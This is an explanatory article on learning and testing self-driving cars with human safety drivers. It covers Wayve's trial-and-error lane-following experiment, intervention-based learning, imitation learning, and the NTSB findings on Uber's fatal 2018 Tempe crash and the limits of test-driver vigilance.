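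Supporters of these methods answer that caution is greatest at the start and decreases as the program gathers data. There is some evidence for this. In one simulated task, Wendl and colleagues started from three policies with different levels of caution, and all three runs reached good performance without exceeding the cost limit. The 2026 work on directional constraints is meant to make ATACOM explore more efficiently, but its tests are also in simulation.

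Even with more data, SafeOpt and the method from Vignola and colleagues can reach only settings or policies connected to the starting point by a series of safe steps. If the best gain is 3.0 but every gain between 1.6 and 2.4 would crash the drone, SafeOpt will stay below 1.6 however long it runs. To find the better setting, engineers would need a second safe starting point above the gap. If that point came from a simulator, they would have to trust the simulator enough to fly the drone at that gain.

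## Cars trained by trial and error with a driver ready to take over

The methods that protect drones and robot arms with calculated limits need a boundary that someone can write as a formula, such as the edge of an air-hockey table. Safe driving is much harder to define this way, so two teams that let real vehicles learn by trial put a person in the driver's seat. The driver's interventions prevented crashes and supplied the signal that the program learned from.

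### Wayve's car and its private road

In *Learning to Drive in a Day*, Kendall, Hawke and colleagues (2018) at the start-up Wayve taught a two-seat electric car to follow a lane along 250 metres of private road. The team added motors to the steering and brakes of the car, a 500 kg Renault Twizy, and mounted one camera on its roof. The policy used the camera image, speed and steering angle to set a steering position from −1 to 1 and a target speed.

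At every step, the car earned a reward equal to its forward speed until the driver took over, so the total grew with the distance covered. One network chose the actions, and a second estimated the future reward of each action, as the simulated braking car's program did for its four levels of braking. Each step's reward counted 0.9 times as much as the one before. If the car could keep going at 2 m/s indefinitely, its situation was worth 2/(1 − 0.9) = 20 points, compared with 2 points if the driver was going to take over after one more step.

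Kendall and colleagues describe their Wayve experiment as the first use of deep reinforcement learning (which uses multi-layer neural networks) to drive a real car. They acknowledge a 2007 experiment in which a car learned to follow a GPS path in an area without obstacles. That car's reward depended on its distance from the path, whereas Wayve's needed no map because the driver judged when the car had gone wrong.

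The driver ran the experiment by choosing among four tasks:

- **Train:** the car drives with random noise added to its commands, and the program updates the policy.
- **Test:** the car drives without noise, and the policy stays the same.
- **Undo:** the program discards the last episode and restores the earlier policy. The team needed this when an episode ended for a reason other than bad driving, commonly because someone else wanted to use the road.
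- **Done:** the experiment ends.

An episode ended when the driver used the steering wheel or a pedal, switched off the automation or pressed the emergency stop. It also ended if the car exceeded 10 km/h. The driver then returned the car to the centre of the lane, which took about 10 seconds. Meanwhile, the program spent about 25 seconds updating the policy, so the manual reset added almost no time.

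The low speed made mistakes fairly harmless. At 10 km/h the car has about 1,900 joules of kinetic energy, less than 2% of what the 1,800 kg car in the earlier example has at 40 km/h. A driver who reacts in one second and brakes at 5 m/s² can stop it within about 3.6 metres.

Kendall and colleagues started the policy from random values, but they used a simulator to choose how fast it should learn, how many updates to make between episodes and when an episode should end. Their simulator generated country roads with varying surfaces, markings and bends, and a simulated car learned to follow them within 10 episodes. In simulation, ending episodes conservatively gave a better policy. If the same is true on a real road, a driver who takes over early helps the car learn as well as protecting it.

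### Noise in the steering

The car explored using Ornstein-Uhlenbeck noise, the gradually changing disturbance that researchers also tested on a simulated model of the walking robot Leo. In Wayve's simulator, θ, the rate at which the disturbance returns to its average, was 0.6, and σ, the strength of the new randomness, was 0.4. With an average of zero, 40% of each disturbance therefore carried over to the next step. A push of 0.5 to the left would leave 0.2 at the next step and 0.08 at the one after, plus any new randomness. The long-run standard deviation is

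σ / √(1 − (1 − θ)²) = 0.4 / √0.84 ≈ 0.44

This is large for a steering scale from −1 to 1, since the noise alone would exceed 0.5 to one side or the other about a quarter of the time.

The carry-over matters because a car's position depends on its steering over many steps. If every disturbance were independent, pushes to the left and right would often cancel out, and the car would stay near the middle of the lane. With a 40% carry-over, the average disturbance over ten steps is typically almost 1.5 times as large, so the car more often reaches the edges of the lane, where it can learn to steer back.

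These settings are for the simulated car. Kendall and colleagues adjusted the noise until the Twizy behaved much like the simulated car, but they do not give the new values.

They also describe a trade-off between useful noise and the driver's comfort. Stronger noise covers more combinations of situations and actions, but weaker noise that returns quickly to zero is easier for the driver to anticipate. For example, with θ at 0.15 and the same σ, the standard deviation would rise to 0.76 and a disturbance would take more than four steps to halve, making it harder for the driver to tell whether the car was drifting because of the noise or because of a mistake by the policy. Comfort is therefore partly a safety matter, since a driver who cannot anticipate the car may take over too late.

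### Fifteen minutes of training

The team tested two versions of the learner. One worked directly from the camera's pixels. The other first compressed each image into a short list of numbers, using a network called a variational autoencoder that learns to reconstruct images from such lists. Kendall and colleagues report the best result for each, along with two simple policies for comparison:

| Policy | Training episodes | Training distance | Training time | Interventions in the test |
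|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random actions | – | – | – | 34 |
| Straight ahead at constant speed | – | – | – | 11 |
| Learned from pixels | 35 | 298.8 m | 37 min | 1 |
| Learned from compressed images | 11 | 195.5 m | 15 min | 0 |

The better version drove 195.5 metres during training, less than the length of the road. At 5 km/h, that takes under two and a half minutes, so most of the 15 minutes probably went on updates, resets and tests.

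Compressing the images made little difference in simulation, but on the road it cut the number of episodes from 35 to 11. The team attributes the difference to the greater visual complexity of the real world. A developer who relied only on the simulator might have left the compression out.

The test covered only 250 metres. A policy that needs an intervention every 83 metres on average would still complete that distance without one about 5% of the time, and reporting only the best result makes it more likely that the reported run was lucky. The experiment still shows convincingly that the car learned something, since driving straight ahead required 11 interventions on the same road.

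Wayve had much larger plans for the method. New Atlas' *AI algorithm teaches a car to drive from scratch in 20 minutes* quotes a blog post in which Wayve asks readers to imagine a fleet of cars that starts at 95% of a human driver's quality. Wayve suggests that the fleet might reach 99% after a month of learning from its drivers' interventions.

Kendall and colleagues note a problem with this plan: as the car improves, interventions become rarer and the training signal weakens. During the Twizy's best training run, an episode ended about every 18 metres. A car that needs help once every 1,000 km would have to drive about 56,000 times as far for each correction. They also note that a car rewarded only for uninterrupted driving may learn to avoid difficult manoeuvres, such as right turns in Britain, which cross oncoming traffic.

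### Learning from the driver's corrections

In Wayve's experiment, the program learned that the driver had taken over but not what the driver did next. *From Learning to Mastery* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a method, H-DSAC, that also learns from the driver's actions after taking over. It treats each intervention as a demonstration, much as HIL-SERL does for robot arms.

Suppose the vehicle is heading for a parked car. The policy proposes steering slightly right, but the driver overrides it and steers left. The program gives the driver's action a value of +1 in that situation and the policy's action a value of −1. There is no other reward, not even for speed or progress.

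Most steps involve no intervention, so the program has to estimate their values from what follows. The basic rule is

value of this action = γ × value of the next action

where γ is slightly below 1. If γ is 0.99 (an invented figure) and the policy's action ten steps later has a value of −1, the value of the current action is about −0.90. The policy therefore learns to avoid the steps that led to the intervention. The full method also encourages some variety in the actions and estimates how uncertain each value is.

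Li and colleagues trained an unmanned ground vehicle on campus roads at Tianjin University in China. It had laser scanners, cameras, radar and satellite-aided navigation, and a driver could override it with the steering wheel, the pedals or a switch. The policy received the vehicle's position in the lane, 240 distances to surrounding obstacles, and the next 30 checkpoints on its route with instructions such as "turn left", so it did not have to interpret raw images.

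Training lasted 100,000 steps at 10 steps a second. The paper gives the time as about two hours, but that many steps take 2 hours and 47 minutes. The vehicle progressed as follows:

- In the first 10,000 steps (about 17 minutes), it behaved almost randomly and the driver took over often.
- By 40,000 steps, it could drive straight, although its speed still fluctuated.
- At about 50,000 steps, pedestrians, cyclists and other vehicles made the task harder, and interventions rose again for a while.
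- By 80,000 steps (2 hours and 13 minutes), it completed the training route without help.

Li and colleagues write that the campus naturally contained random pedestrians, bicycles and vehicles. They say that the more complex scenes were introduced at around 50,000 steps, which suggests that the earliest training took place in quieter conditions.

After training, the vehicle stopped for a pedestrian crossing the road on its training route. On a route it had not trained on, it passed a stationary vehicle and got through a busy junction. These tasks are harder than following an empty lane. However, Li and colleagues do not give the vehicle's speed or the number of test runs and near misses, so the results are little help in judging how safe the training was.

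### Why a car should not start from scratch in traffic

When another driver wanted to use the road, Wayve's team stopped the episode and discarded it, so the car did not learn to deal with traffic.

The Twizy's driver also had an easier job than a driver in traffic would have. The driver could stop the car in 3.6 metres, but at 50 km/h would need about 33 metres with the same reaction time and braking. Training episodes averaged 18 metres, which a car at 50 km/h covers in 1.3 seconds. If the policy made a mistake about every 18 metres at that speed, the driver would barely have time to correct one before the next.

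The Twizy's training also gave little weight to events even a few seconds ahead. At ten decisions a second, the rate marked on the team's system diagram, an intervention three seconds away would lower the value of a situation by only 0.8 points, from 20 to 19.2. Such a short horizon is enough for keeping to a lane at 10 km/h. But a car that approaches a blind junction too fast may not get into trouble until several seconds later, so the policy would hardly learn to slow down in time.

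The H-DSAC vehicle learned among other road users, but safety depended on the driver while the policy was still behaving almost randomly. This works only if the driver stays alert and reacts in time, but test drivers' attention can lapse.

The study's simulations show that a human supervisor may not prevent every crash. Over 50,000 training steps, with people supplying about 14,800 of the actions, H-DSAC had an average safety cost of 32, with each collision counting as 1. The same type of algorithm without human help had a safety cost of about 7,440 over a million steps, nearly 12 times as much per step. Even with supervision, 32 collisions would be unacceptable on a street. People may react more carefully in a moving vehicle than at a screen, so the simulated figure could overstate the danger in the real experiment, but the paper gives no comparable real-world figure.

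### Wayve turns to imitation

By February 2019, Wayve had demonstrated a car that learned by imitating human drivers. This was a change from a year earlier, when Kendall and colleagues had argued that imitation would be hard to scale because nobody can record an expert's response to every possible situation.

Imitation makes much better use of time on the road than learning from scratch, because a person driving normally produces correct examples continuously, while an untrained policy spends its first attempts leaving the lane. Wayve wrote in *Learned urban driving* (2019) that field work is extremely time-consuming and that the company wanted to learn as much as possible from each hour of vehicle use.

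In *Urban Driving with Conditional Imitation Learning*, Hawke, Shen and colleagues (2019) trained a driving policy on about 30 hours of human driving recorded over six months. The policy received camera images and an instruction to turn left, turn right or go straight, and predicted the steering and speed a human driver would choose. Training reduced the difference between these predictions and the recorded driving.

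The team tested several versions for about 35 km on public roads, mostly on two urban routes of about 1 km each. A driver took over whenever the car drove badly. The best version, which used three cameras, travelled an average of 306 metres between interventions when following the route, and 191 metres when it also had to follow another car that stopped occasionally. Adding motion information raised the share of successful stops behind that car from 65% to 81%.

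More data also helped. A version with one camera needed an intervention every 44 metres after training on a quarter of the data, every 154 metres after three-quarters, and every 222 metres after all of it. The result for the smallest dataset rests on less than a kilometre of test driving, but the overall improvement is large.

The imitating car took no random actions, which removed one source of danger. A driver still had to intervene every few hundred metres to keep it away from parked cars, kerbs and oncoming traffic. The researchers used these interventions only to measure the policy's performance. Hawke and colleagues said that learning from interventions was a vital direction for future work, and Wayve concluded that an efficient system would have to learn from both demonstrations and mistakes.

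Wayve still has people supervise its cars on public roads. In September 2026, Wayve and Uber launched the first supervised autonomous rides in the UK, according to the University of Warwick's *WMG Professor welcomes Wayve-Uber announcement on autonomous rides* (2026).

### Exploring on recorded roads

A policy can also explore without moving a car. *ExploreVLA* (Sheng, Ye and colleagues, 2026) starts with imitation but also trains the policy to predict the images and distances a camera would record as the car moves. This training gives the policy a world model, similar in purpose to the video model that predicts a robot arm's movements in SafeDojo.

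The policy then practises on recorded scenes:

1. It proposes a group of different paths for the next four seconds.
2. A scoring program rates each path from 0 to 1 for avoiding collisions, comfort and progress.
3. The world model predicts the future images along each path. The more uncertain its predictions are, the more novel the path is likely to be.
4. A path whose driving score is above a safety threshold gets a bonus for novelty.
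5. The program makes paths with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely.

For a path above the threshold, the reward is

driving score + λ × novelty

where λ sets the size of the bonus. Suppose λ is 0.1 (an invented value) and the threshold is 0.9, the best of those the team tried. A familiar path with a driving score of 0.95 and a novelty of 0.1 earns 0.96. A less familiar one with scores of 0.92 and 0.6 earns 0.98, so the policy will favour it. A path that would cause a crash might be even more novel, but its low driving score rules out the bonus.

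The threshold keeps the program from rewarding novelty for its own sake, but above the threshold, a new path can beat one with a slightly better driving score. In a test on 1,000 scenes of straight driving, changing the car's direction earned an average novelty score of 0.29, while changing its speed along much the same path earned 0.04. The method may therefore do little to encourage the policy to try different speeds, although speed strongly affects the harm in a collision.

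On a standard benchmark scored out of 100, imitation alone reached 88.50. Reinforcement learning with the driving score, which rates alternative paths, raised this to 90.19. Adding the novelty bonus for exploring unfamiliar paths raised it by only another 0.17 points, to 90.36.

A bad path cannot injure anyone in this kind of training, but other road users in the benchmark do not react to the car. Sheng and colleagues also acknowledge that training on recordings gives the policy little practice in recovering from its own mistakes.

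### Failures that appear only when the policy drives

The best argument for learning on the road is that recordings of human driving contain few examples of a car about to hit the kerb, because people usually stay near the middle of the lane. If a policy trained on these recordings steers slightly too far left, it may reach a position it never encountered in training. Its next command is then more likely to be wrong, which can take the car even further from familiar situations.

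Hawke and colleagues describe a fault that recordings can hide. An imitation policy that receives the car's current speed can learn to repeat that speed as its next command. In a recording this is nearly always close to correct, because speed changes little from moment to moment. On the road, however, the car cannot start moving again after it has stopped. The team reduced a similar problem with motion data by adding random noise to the data during part of the training, so that the policy could not rely on them completely.

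Their tests also show that error on recorded data can be a poor predictor of actual driving. Two versions had almost the same average error on recorded data, 0.097 and 0.099, but on the road the first needed an intervention every 26 metres and the second every 154 metres. The first figure is uncertain because that version drove only 260 metres in total, but the gap is too large to ignore.

Li, Jin and colleagues (2025) write in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning-Based Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving* that a policy trained by reinforcement learning on stored data can misjudge actions that the data do not contain, as with QT-Opt's recorded grasps. They argue that learning through interaction could eventually produce better driving than people can demonstrate.

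These reasons strongly support letting a policy drive before trusting it, but they give less support to letting it change while it drives. Developers can instead send out a fixed version with a test driver, record its failures and retrain it afterwards. This reveals the same faults, and the driver has to deal with only one version at a time.

Learning on the machine itself is fast. Wayve's program could respond to a mistake within about 25 seconds, before the car set off again. But with 11 training episodes in 15 minutes, the driver faced a new policy about every 80 seconds. Each new policy might not behave as the driver had learned to expect, and nobody had tested it. The undo task could restore an earlier policy, but only after the episode had ended.

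Some researchers reduce these problems by using small cars and automatic safeguards. *ReBound* (2026), a paper on one-tenth-scale race cars, argues that learning directly on real vehicles is worthwhile because simulated ones differ from them. It cites one method in which a supervisor program keeps the car safe, and another in which a backup controller returns the car to its path after it leaves the track. The second method automates much of what Wayve's driver did between episodes.

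*Beyond Safe Execution* (2026) applies several of these safeguards to a larger ground vehicle. Its policy starts from 24 human demonstrations of driving around obstacles, 12 on each side, so it does not begin by driving at random. During further training, a safety controller checks the policy's proposed path and calculates the steering and speed commands itself. The training tasks are passing an obstacle with one side blocked and driving a figure of eight around two obstacles. The researchers then stop updating the policy and test it on a cornering layout left out of training. This approach is more cautious, but the course is far simpler than a street.

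## Uber's fatal test crash in Tempe and the limits of test drivers

Companies that test automated cars in traffic usually keep the software fixed during the drive and rely on a test driver to correct its errors. On 18 March 2018, one of Uber's test cars struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. She was the first pedestrian known to have been killed by a self-driving car. The car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, and a test driver was behind the wheel.

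The fullest account is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a US federal agency that investigates accidents but does not assign blame. According to the report, Uber had fitted a Volvo XC90 with its own driving system, which used cameras, radar and lidar (a laser scanner that measures distance). Shortly before 10 pm, the car was driving itself around an 18 km test route for the second time that evening. Uber's fleet had driven the route about 50,000 times, and the test driver, whom Uber called an operator, had completed it 73 times.

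### The last six seconds

| Seconds before impact | Speed (km/h) | Software's classification of Herzberg | Predicted movement or response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 71 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | 72 | Unknown object | Standing still |
| 4.2 | 72 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | 72 | Vehicle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 72 | Switches between vehicle and unknown object | Switches between standing still and travelling along the next lane |
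| 2.6 | 72 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | 72 | Bicycle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 70 | Unknown object | Standing still, partly in the car's lane; the car plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | 70 | Bicycle | In the car's path; a one-second delay begins |
| 0.2 | 65 | Bicycle | The delay ends; an alert sounds and the car plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | 63 | – | The operator turns the steering wheel |

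The car slowed slightly before the alert because it was approaching a right turn at the next junction, not in response to Herzberg. The operator did not brake until 0.7 seconds after the impact.

The software predicted an object's path from its type and its earlier positions. Whenever the type changed, it discarded the earlier positions. It then usually treated the object as stationary, because a single position gives no speed. When the classification stayed the same for a moment, it predicted that a vehicle or bicycle would follow its lane. Until 1.5 seconds before impact, neither prediction placed Herzberg in the car's lane.

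The discarded positions would have been enough to show that she was crossing. A person walking at 1.4 m/s moves 0.7 metres sideways in half a second and about 6 metres in the 4.4 seconds between the first detection and the moment the software recognised an emergency.

The software never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian. The NTSB attributes this to a design that did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Yet Uber had used motorised dummies on a closed course to train its operators to watch for such people, and operators told investigators that they encountered them routinely. Uber therefore knew about the hazard and relied on the operator to deal with it.

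### A delay before braking

Uber's software treated a situation as an emergency if avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 m/s², or increasing the braking by more than 5 m/s² each second. It then held back its brakes for one second while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. Uber called this "action suppression" and had added it because false alarms could make the car brake or swerve violently.

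The operator was supposed to take over during that second, but no alert sounded when it began. After that second, the software would brake as hard as its limits allowed only if doing so could still prevent the collision. If not, it sounded an alert and slowed the car gradually. It was not designed to brake hard just to make a collision less severe.

When the delay began, the car was about 22 metres from the point of impact. Stopping in that distance would have required braking at about 8.4 m/s², more than Uber's limit but slightly less than the 9 m/s² police determined the car could average on that road. Braking at 7 m/s² from that moment would have reduced the impact speed from 63 km/h to about 30 km/h, and the car's kinetic energy at impact by more than three-quarters. These figures assume that the brakes reach full force instantly, which real brakes cannot do.

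However, removing the delay alone would have helped much less. Uber limited the increase in deceleration to 5 m/s² each second, so the car would have needed 1.4 seconds to reach 7 m/s² and would have hit Herzberg at roughly 55 km/h. Uber later removed the delay and quadrupled that limit.

The Volvo came with its own collision warning and automatic emergency braking, which could detect pedestrians. Both switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. The two companies considered the systems incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and the Volvo's brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands.

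Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movement to estimate what its system would have done. The system would have warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and started braking at 1.4 seconds. In 17 variations the car missed her, because slowing down gave her time to walk clear. In the other three it hit her at less than 16 km/h. The simulation was the manufacturer's own and assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, so the true margin was probably smaller. After the crash, Uber addressed the obstacles to running both systems by changing its radar frequency and working with Volvo on rules for which system's braking commands take priority.

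Uber also ran its own simulation, using software from September 2018 that kept an object's earlier positions after reclassifying it. The new version recognised the pedestrian from 88 metres away and began to brake more than four seconds before the original impact time. Developers can repair a known fault this way, but the simulation does not reveal faults they have not yet found.

### The operator's attention

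A camera inside the car recorded where the operator was looking. She looked down towards the bottom of the centre console for 34% of the 31.5 minutes that the car was moving on public roads. Her longest glance lasted 26.5 seconds, on the stretch of road where the crash happened on the next lap. In the final three minutes, she looked down 23 times. The last glance began about six seconds before the impact and lasted five seconds, during which the car travelled about 100 metres.

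The operator told investigators that she had been looking at the tablet used to report problems with the software and that her personal phone was in her bag. But the tablet recorded no interaction during the last 19 minutes, and streaming companies' records show her account was playing a television programme throughout the trip.

Dashboard video, in which Herzberg appears only about two seconds before the impact, made the crash look harder to avoid than it was. Tempe's police chief initially suggested that any driver would have had difficulty avoiding it. The NTSB found that the road was considerably brighter than it looked in the video. In a later test at the site, a police officer driving the same car could see a colleague in similar dark clothing from 194 metres away.

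A driver who reacts in one second and brakes at 7 m/s² needs about 49 metres to stop from 72 km/h. Herzberg was about 107 metres from the car when its radar first detected her, and nothing blocked the operator's view. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. The police eventually called the crash "entirely avoidable".

### Cause, contributing failures and criminal charges

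According to the NTSB, the probable cause of the crash was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the automated driving system because she was distracted by her phone. The NTSB ruled out fatigue, lack of driving experience and ignorance of how the system worked. She had completed at least three weeks of training and had been rewarded for her job performance a few months before the crash.

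The board also found that Uber contributed to the crash by assessing risks poorly, overseeing operators ineffectively, and doing too little to guard against automation complacency, the tendency to stop watching a machine closely once it seems reliable. It traced all of these failures to an inadequate safety culture. Uber's test division employed more than 1,000 people but had no safety department and no manager whose only job was to assess the risks of road testing.

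Uber had also removed the second person from its test cars. Until autumn 2017, one operator watched the road from the driver's seat while another sat beside them and recorded unusual events. Uber then gave both jobs to the driver, on the grounds that a new tablet had made recording simpler. It told investigators that the change let it put more cars on the road. General Motors' self-driving company Cruise still used two people, according to Fortune (2019). A second person could have noticed the driver watching television, even if, as an Uber spokesman said, they had been there only to handle data.

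Every Uber test car had an inward-facing camera that could have revealed the problem, but managers usually reviewed the video only after someone reported a possible violation. Between April 2017 and February 2018, such reviews identified 18 operators who had broken the phone policy. Uber dismissed nine and retrained the other nine. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed this operator's video before the crash.

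Uber's accident record gave little warning. Its test cars had been in 37 earlier crashes and incidents while driving themselves. Another vehicle hit the test car in 33 of them, and the test car hit something in only two, once a bent post and once a parked car. A company judging its safety by these numbers might have concluded that other drivers were the main danger.

Arizona did not check Uber's precautions before testing began. A 2015 order by the governor required only that someone, inside or outside the car, be able to direct its movement if necessary. A new order, issued 17 days before the crash, required companies testing cars with nobody inside to send the state a written statement of compliance. Companies testing with a person on board did not have to send one, even though that person's attention was the main safeguard. The NTSB found that the state transport department's insufficient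 oversight contributed to the crash. It urged Arizona to have experts review each company's plan for dealing with inattentive operators before granting a permit.

Herzberg's decision to cross there was the remaining factor. The NTSB considered the level of methamphetamine in her blood a strong sign of impairment. But other people crossed there too. A one-day count three months later recorded 66 pedestrians and 12 cyclists along that part of the road, although a nearby music event may have raised the numbers. Signs directed people to the crosswalk 116 metres away, but the central reservation had a decorative brick pattern that looked like a footpath. The city later replaced the bricks with rocks.

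In March 2019, a county prosecutor found no basis for holding Uber criminally liable. Prosecutors later charged the operator, Rafaela Vasquez, with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to endangerment, and the court sentenced her to three years' probation. The outcome for Vasquez is consistent with the NTSB's findings about Uber, because the board aims to prevent future crashes and may name failures that break no criminal law.

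### Why watching is harder than driving

The driver of an ordinary car has to steer every few seconds, so lapses in attention soon become noticeable. A test driver whose car steers itself can look away for 20 seconds without consequence, and each uneventful glance makes the next one seem safer. Vasquez had driven the route dozens of times, and her longest glance at the console, on the same road less than half an hour earlier, had passed without incident.

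Psychologists studied this problem long before automated cars existed. In *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948), Norman Mackworth asked people to spend two hours watching a pointer move around a blank dial, one step per second. Twelve times every half hour, at irregular intervals, the pointer jumped twice the usual distance, and the observer had to press a key. People missed about 15% of the jumps in the first half hour and more than a quarter in later half hours, even though they had no phone to distract them and knew more jumps were coming.

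These percentages do not apply directly to driving. A road is more interesting than a blank dial, and a hazard on it usually stays visible for longer than one jump of a pointer. But a test driver may wait hours for an error that matters, while one step in 150 was a signal in Mackworth's test.

Even an attentive person needs time to take control. Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, had 26 people ride in a simulated automated car that periodically prompted them to resume driving. The drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds. Nothing was urgent, so the longest times would probably be shorter in an emergency. But the drivers were told when to take over. In Tempe, the alert came 0.2 seconds before the impact, and a test driver cannot expect any alert if the software has failed to recognise the hazard.

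A test driver also has to judge whether the car is making a mistake. Suppose a car travelling at 72 km/h normally brakes for a stationary obstacle at a comfortable 3 m/s². It has to start braking about 67 metres away. If it does not, the driver can still stop in time by braking at 7 m/s² from 29 metres away. The car travels between those two points in 1.9 seconds. A driver who waits to see whether the software will brake, and needs one second to react, therefore has only 0.9 seconds to decide that it will not.

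The driver could take over earlier each time, but would then often interrupt software that was about to brake correctly, and the test would not show what the car would have done. Early interventions did little harm in Wayve's private-road experiment because the car was slow and learned from them. A company measuring how well software performs in traffic, when that software does not change during the test, learns more by letting it finish a manoeuvre, but waiting leaves the driver less time to correct a mistake.

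### Testing the driver and the car together

Philip Koopman and Beth Osyk made this conflict part of a wider argument in *Safety Argument Considerations for Public Road Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2019). They hold that the public's safety during a road test depends on the software and its human supervisor working together. A company should therefore have a safety case (a structured argument backed by evidence) for the two as a combined system, rather than just showing that the software is promising and putting a licensed driver behind the wheel.

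The basic relation is

rate of uncorrected failures = rate of software failures × share of failures the driver does not correct

A company cannot assume that testing gets safer as its software improves, because the test driver may pay less attention when errors are rarer. Suppose the software makes a dangerous error every 10 km and the driver, kept busy by these errors, misses one in 1,000. An uncorrected error then occurs about every 10,000 km. If the developers improve the software until it errs only every 100 km, but the driver relaxes and misses one in 50, an uncorrected error occurs about every 5,000 km, which makes the test twice as dangerous. These numbers are invented, and a real driver's performance might not fall that far.

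Koopman and Osyk divide the case for safe supervision into three parts: the supervisor must be alert enough to respond in time, the response must bring the car to safety, and the software must fail in ways that a person can realistically catch. Uber's car failed badly on the third part, because it kept a steady speed in its lane while its internal predictions changed several times, and those changes were not apparent to someone in the driver's seat.

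Training mainly improves how test drivers respond to an emergency, because practice on a closed course can teach them to brake and steer correctly. It does less to keep them attentive. Uber's operators had practised with dummies and passed written and driving tests, and the company had told them to keep their hands just above the wheel and a foot above the brake. Vasquez still watched a television programme despite her training.

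Shift limits are meant to reduce the decline in attention that Mackworth measured. Before the crash, Uber let its operators drive for up to ten hours and required a break at least every four and a half hours. Afterwards, it cut the limit to four hours in the driver's seat per shift and required a break after two. But the new schedule would not have prevented this crash by itself, since Vasquez had been on duty and driving for only about 45 minutes.

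Monitoring addresses her behavior more directly. Uber's new cameras sounded a chime when the test driver looked away from the road for several seconds, and sent a report to a supervisor. If the chime came after three seconds, for example, it would have sounded during seven of her glances in the last three minutes alone. Monitoring reduces visible distraction but may miss daydreaming, because a camera can check where someone is looking much more easily than whether they are thinking about the road.

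Uber also brought back the second person. If each person independently missed one error in 50, both would miss the same error once in 2,500. Real pairs are unlikely to do that well, because both people watch the same reliable car and may relax together or distract each other by talking. The person in the passenger seat also has to warn the driver, which takes up part of the short time available.

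The car must also give up control as soon as the driver tries to take it. Uber's system disengaged when the operator braked, steered, accelerated or pressed a red knob, and Vasquez's last-moment steering switched it off. Engineers still need to test this function when other parts of the system have failed, because a takeover button that depends on the same computer as the driving software could stop working just when the driver needs it.

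All of these safeguards are easier to satisfy at lower speeds. When Uber resumed road tests in December 2018, it drove only on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, at up to 40 km/h. At that speed, a driver with a one-second reaction time can stop within about 20 metres, compared with 49 metres at the speed of the Tempe car. But testers learn little from a slow loop near the office about how the software behaves on faster roads.

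Proving that supervision works would take a lot of evidence. A company could create artificial faults on a closed course and count how many its drivers miss. To show with 95% confidence that they miss no more than one in 1,000, it would need about 3,000 faults with no misses. Drivers who expect a fault every few minutes would also probably pay more attention than they would on an ordinary evening in traffic. Companies would therefore find it hard to demonstrate what Koopman and Osyk's argument requires. It is even harder for a car maker whose supervisors are its own customers, since it has less control over their training and hours.

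### Avride's crashes with monitors present

A 2026 federal investigation of Avride, whose automated Hyundai cars carry Uber passengers, provides more recent evidence about trained monitors. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, opened the investigation after 16 crashes in Dallas and Austin in which Avride's software was driving. One person was injured and nobody died.

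According to The Next Web, the crashes happened between December 2025 and March 2026. Cars changed lanes into the path of other vehicles, failed to stop for slow or stationary ones, and hit objects in the road. A monitor sat in the driver's seat in all 16 crashes but tried to intervene in only one.

Monitors may respond to a larger share of dangerous errors than one in 16, because an intervention that prevents a crash leaves no crash to investigate. If Avride's monitors had faced 1,000 dangerous errors and prevented 984 crashes, they would have succeeded more than 98% of the time, and the investigation could still have started with the same 16 cases. Without the number of successful interventions and the distance driven, nobody outside the company can calculate how well the monitors performed.

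The figure is more useful for understanding how supervision fails. In 15 cases, the monitors did not try to brake or steer, which suggests that they usually noticed the danger too late, expected the software to cope, or had too little time to act. If they had usually noticed the danger but chosen the wrong response, more of the crashes should have included an attempt to do so. The Autopian suggests that they may not have been paying attention, but calls this speculation. Avride told the site that it welcomed the chance to help the agency understand the matter better.

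A recall followed. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E059* describes software that could make inaccurate sideways movements "with high confidence" and might therefore fail to prevent a collision. Such errors are hard to supervise because software with high confidence in a wrong movement has nothing to trigger a request for help. The report cites 21 incidents behind the investigation, reported between December 2025 and April 2026, compared with 16 in the agency's opening summary.

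The Avride cases are much less severe than Uber's crash and do not show the same neglect by the company. They show, however, that eight years later a trained person in the driver's seat still did not reliably stop a test car from driving into something that person could have seen.

### Injuries to test drivers

Self-driving cars can also injure the test drivers who supervise them. The news site TechCrunch obtained workplace-injury records for Alphabet's Waymo and Amazon's Zoox, two of the largest American robotaxi companies. SlashGear's *Robotaxis Are Leaving Test Drivers Beaten, Battered And Bruised* reports at least 24 injuries from sudden braking and swerving in 2024 and 2025, including whiplash and sprains.

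Transdev, a contractor that employs test drivers for Waymo, reported 11 injuries in 2025 in San Francisco, Los Angeles and Phoenix, according to BGR's *Waymo And Zoox Robotaxi Test Drivers Left Injured From Self-Driving Cars*. Most resulted from aggressive braking. One driver in Phoenix was off work for more than 150 days after the car braked for no clear reason.

Zoox's test drivers told TechCrunch that its modified Toyota Highlanders were still braking too hard in July 2026. SlashGear reports that this can happen at almost any speed when the software detects something incorrectly. Uber had built its one-second delay to avoid this kind of false alarm. The injuries show that Uber's concern was reasonable, although its remedy was dangerous. Braking at every doubtful object may injure the people inside the car or cause a rear-end collision, but waiting until the software is certain may lead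 it to hit a pedestrian.

Of the 37 earlier crashes and incidents in Uber's records, 25 were rear-end collisions, which unnecessary braking could plausibly cause. But the NTSB does not report how many of them followed a sudden stop, and human drivers also run into the back of cars that brake normally.

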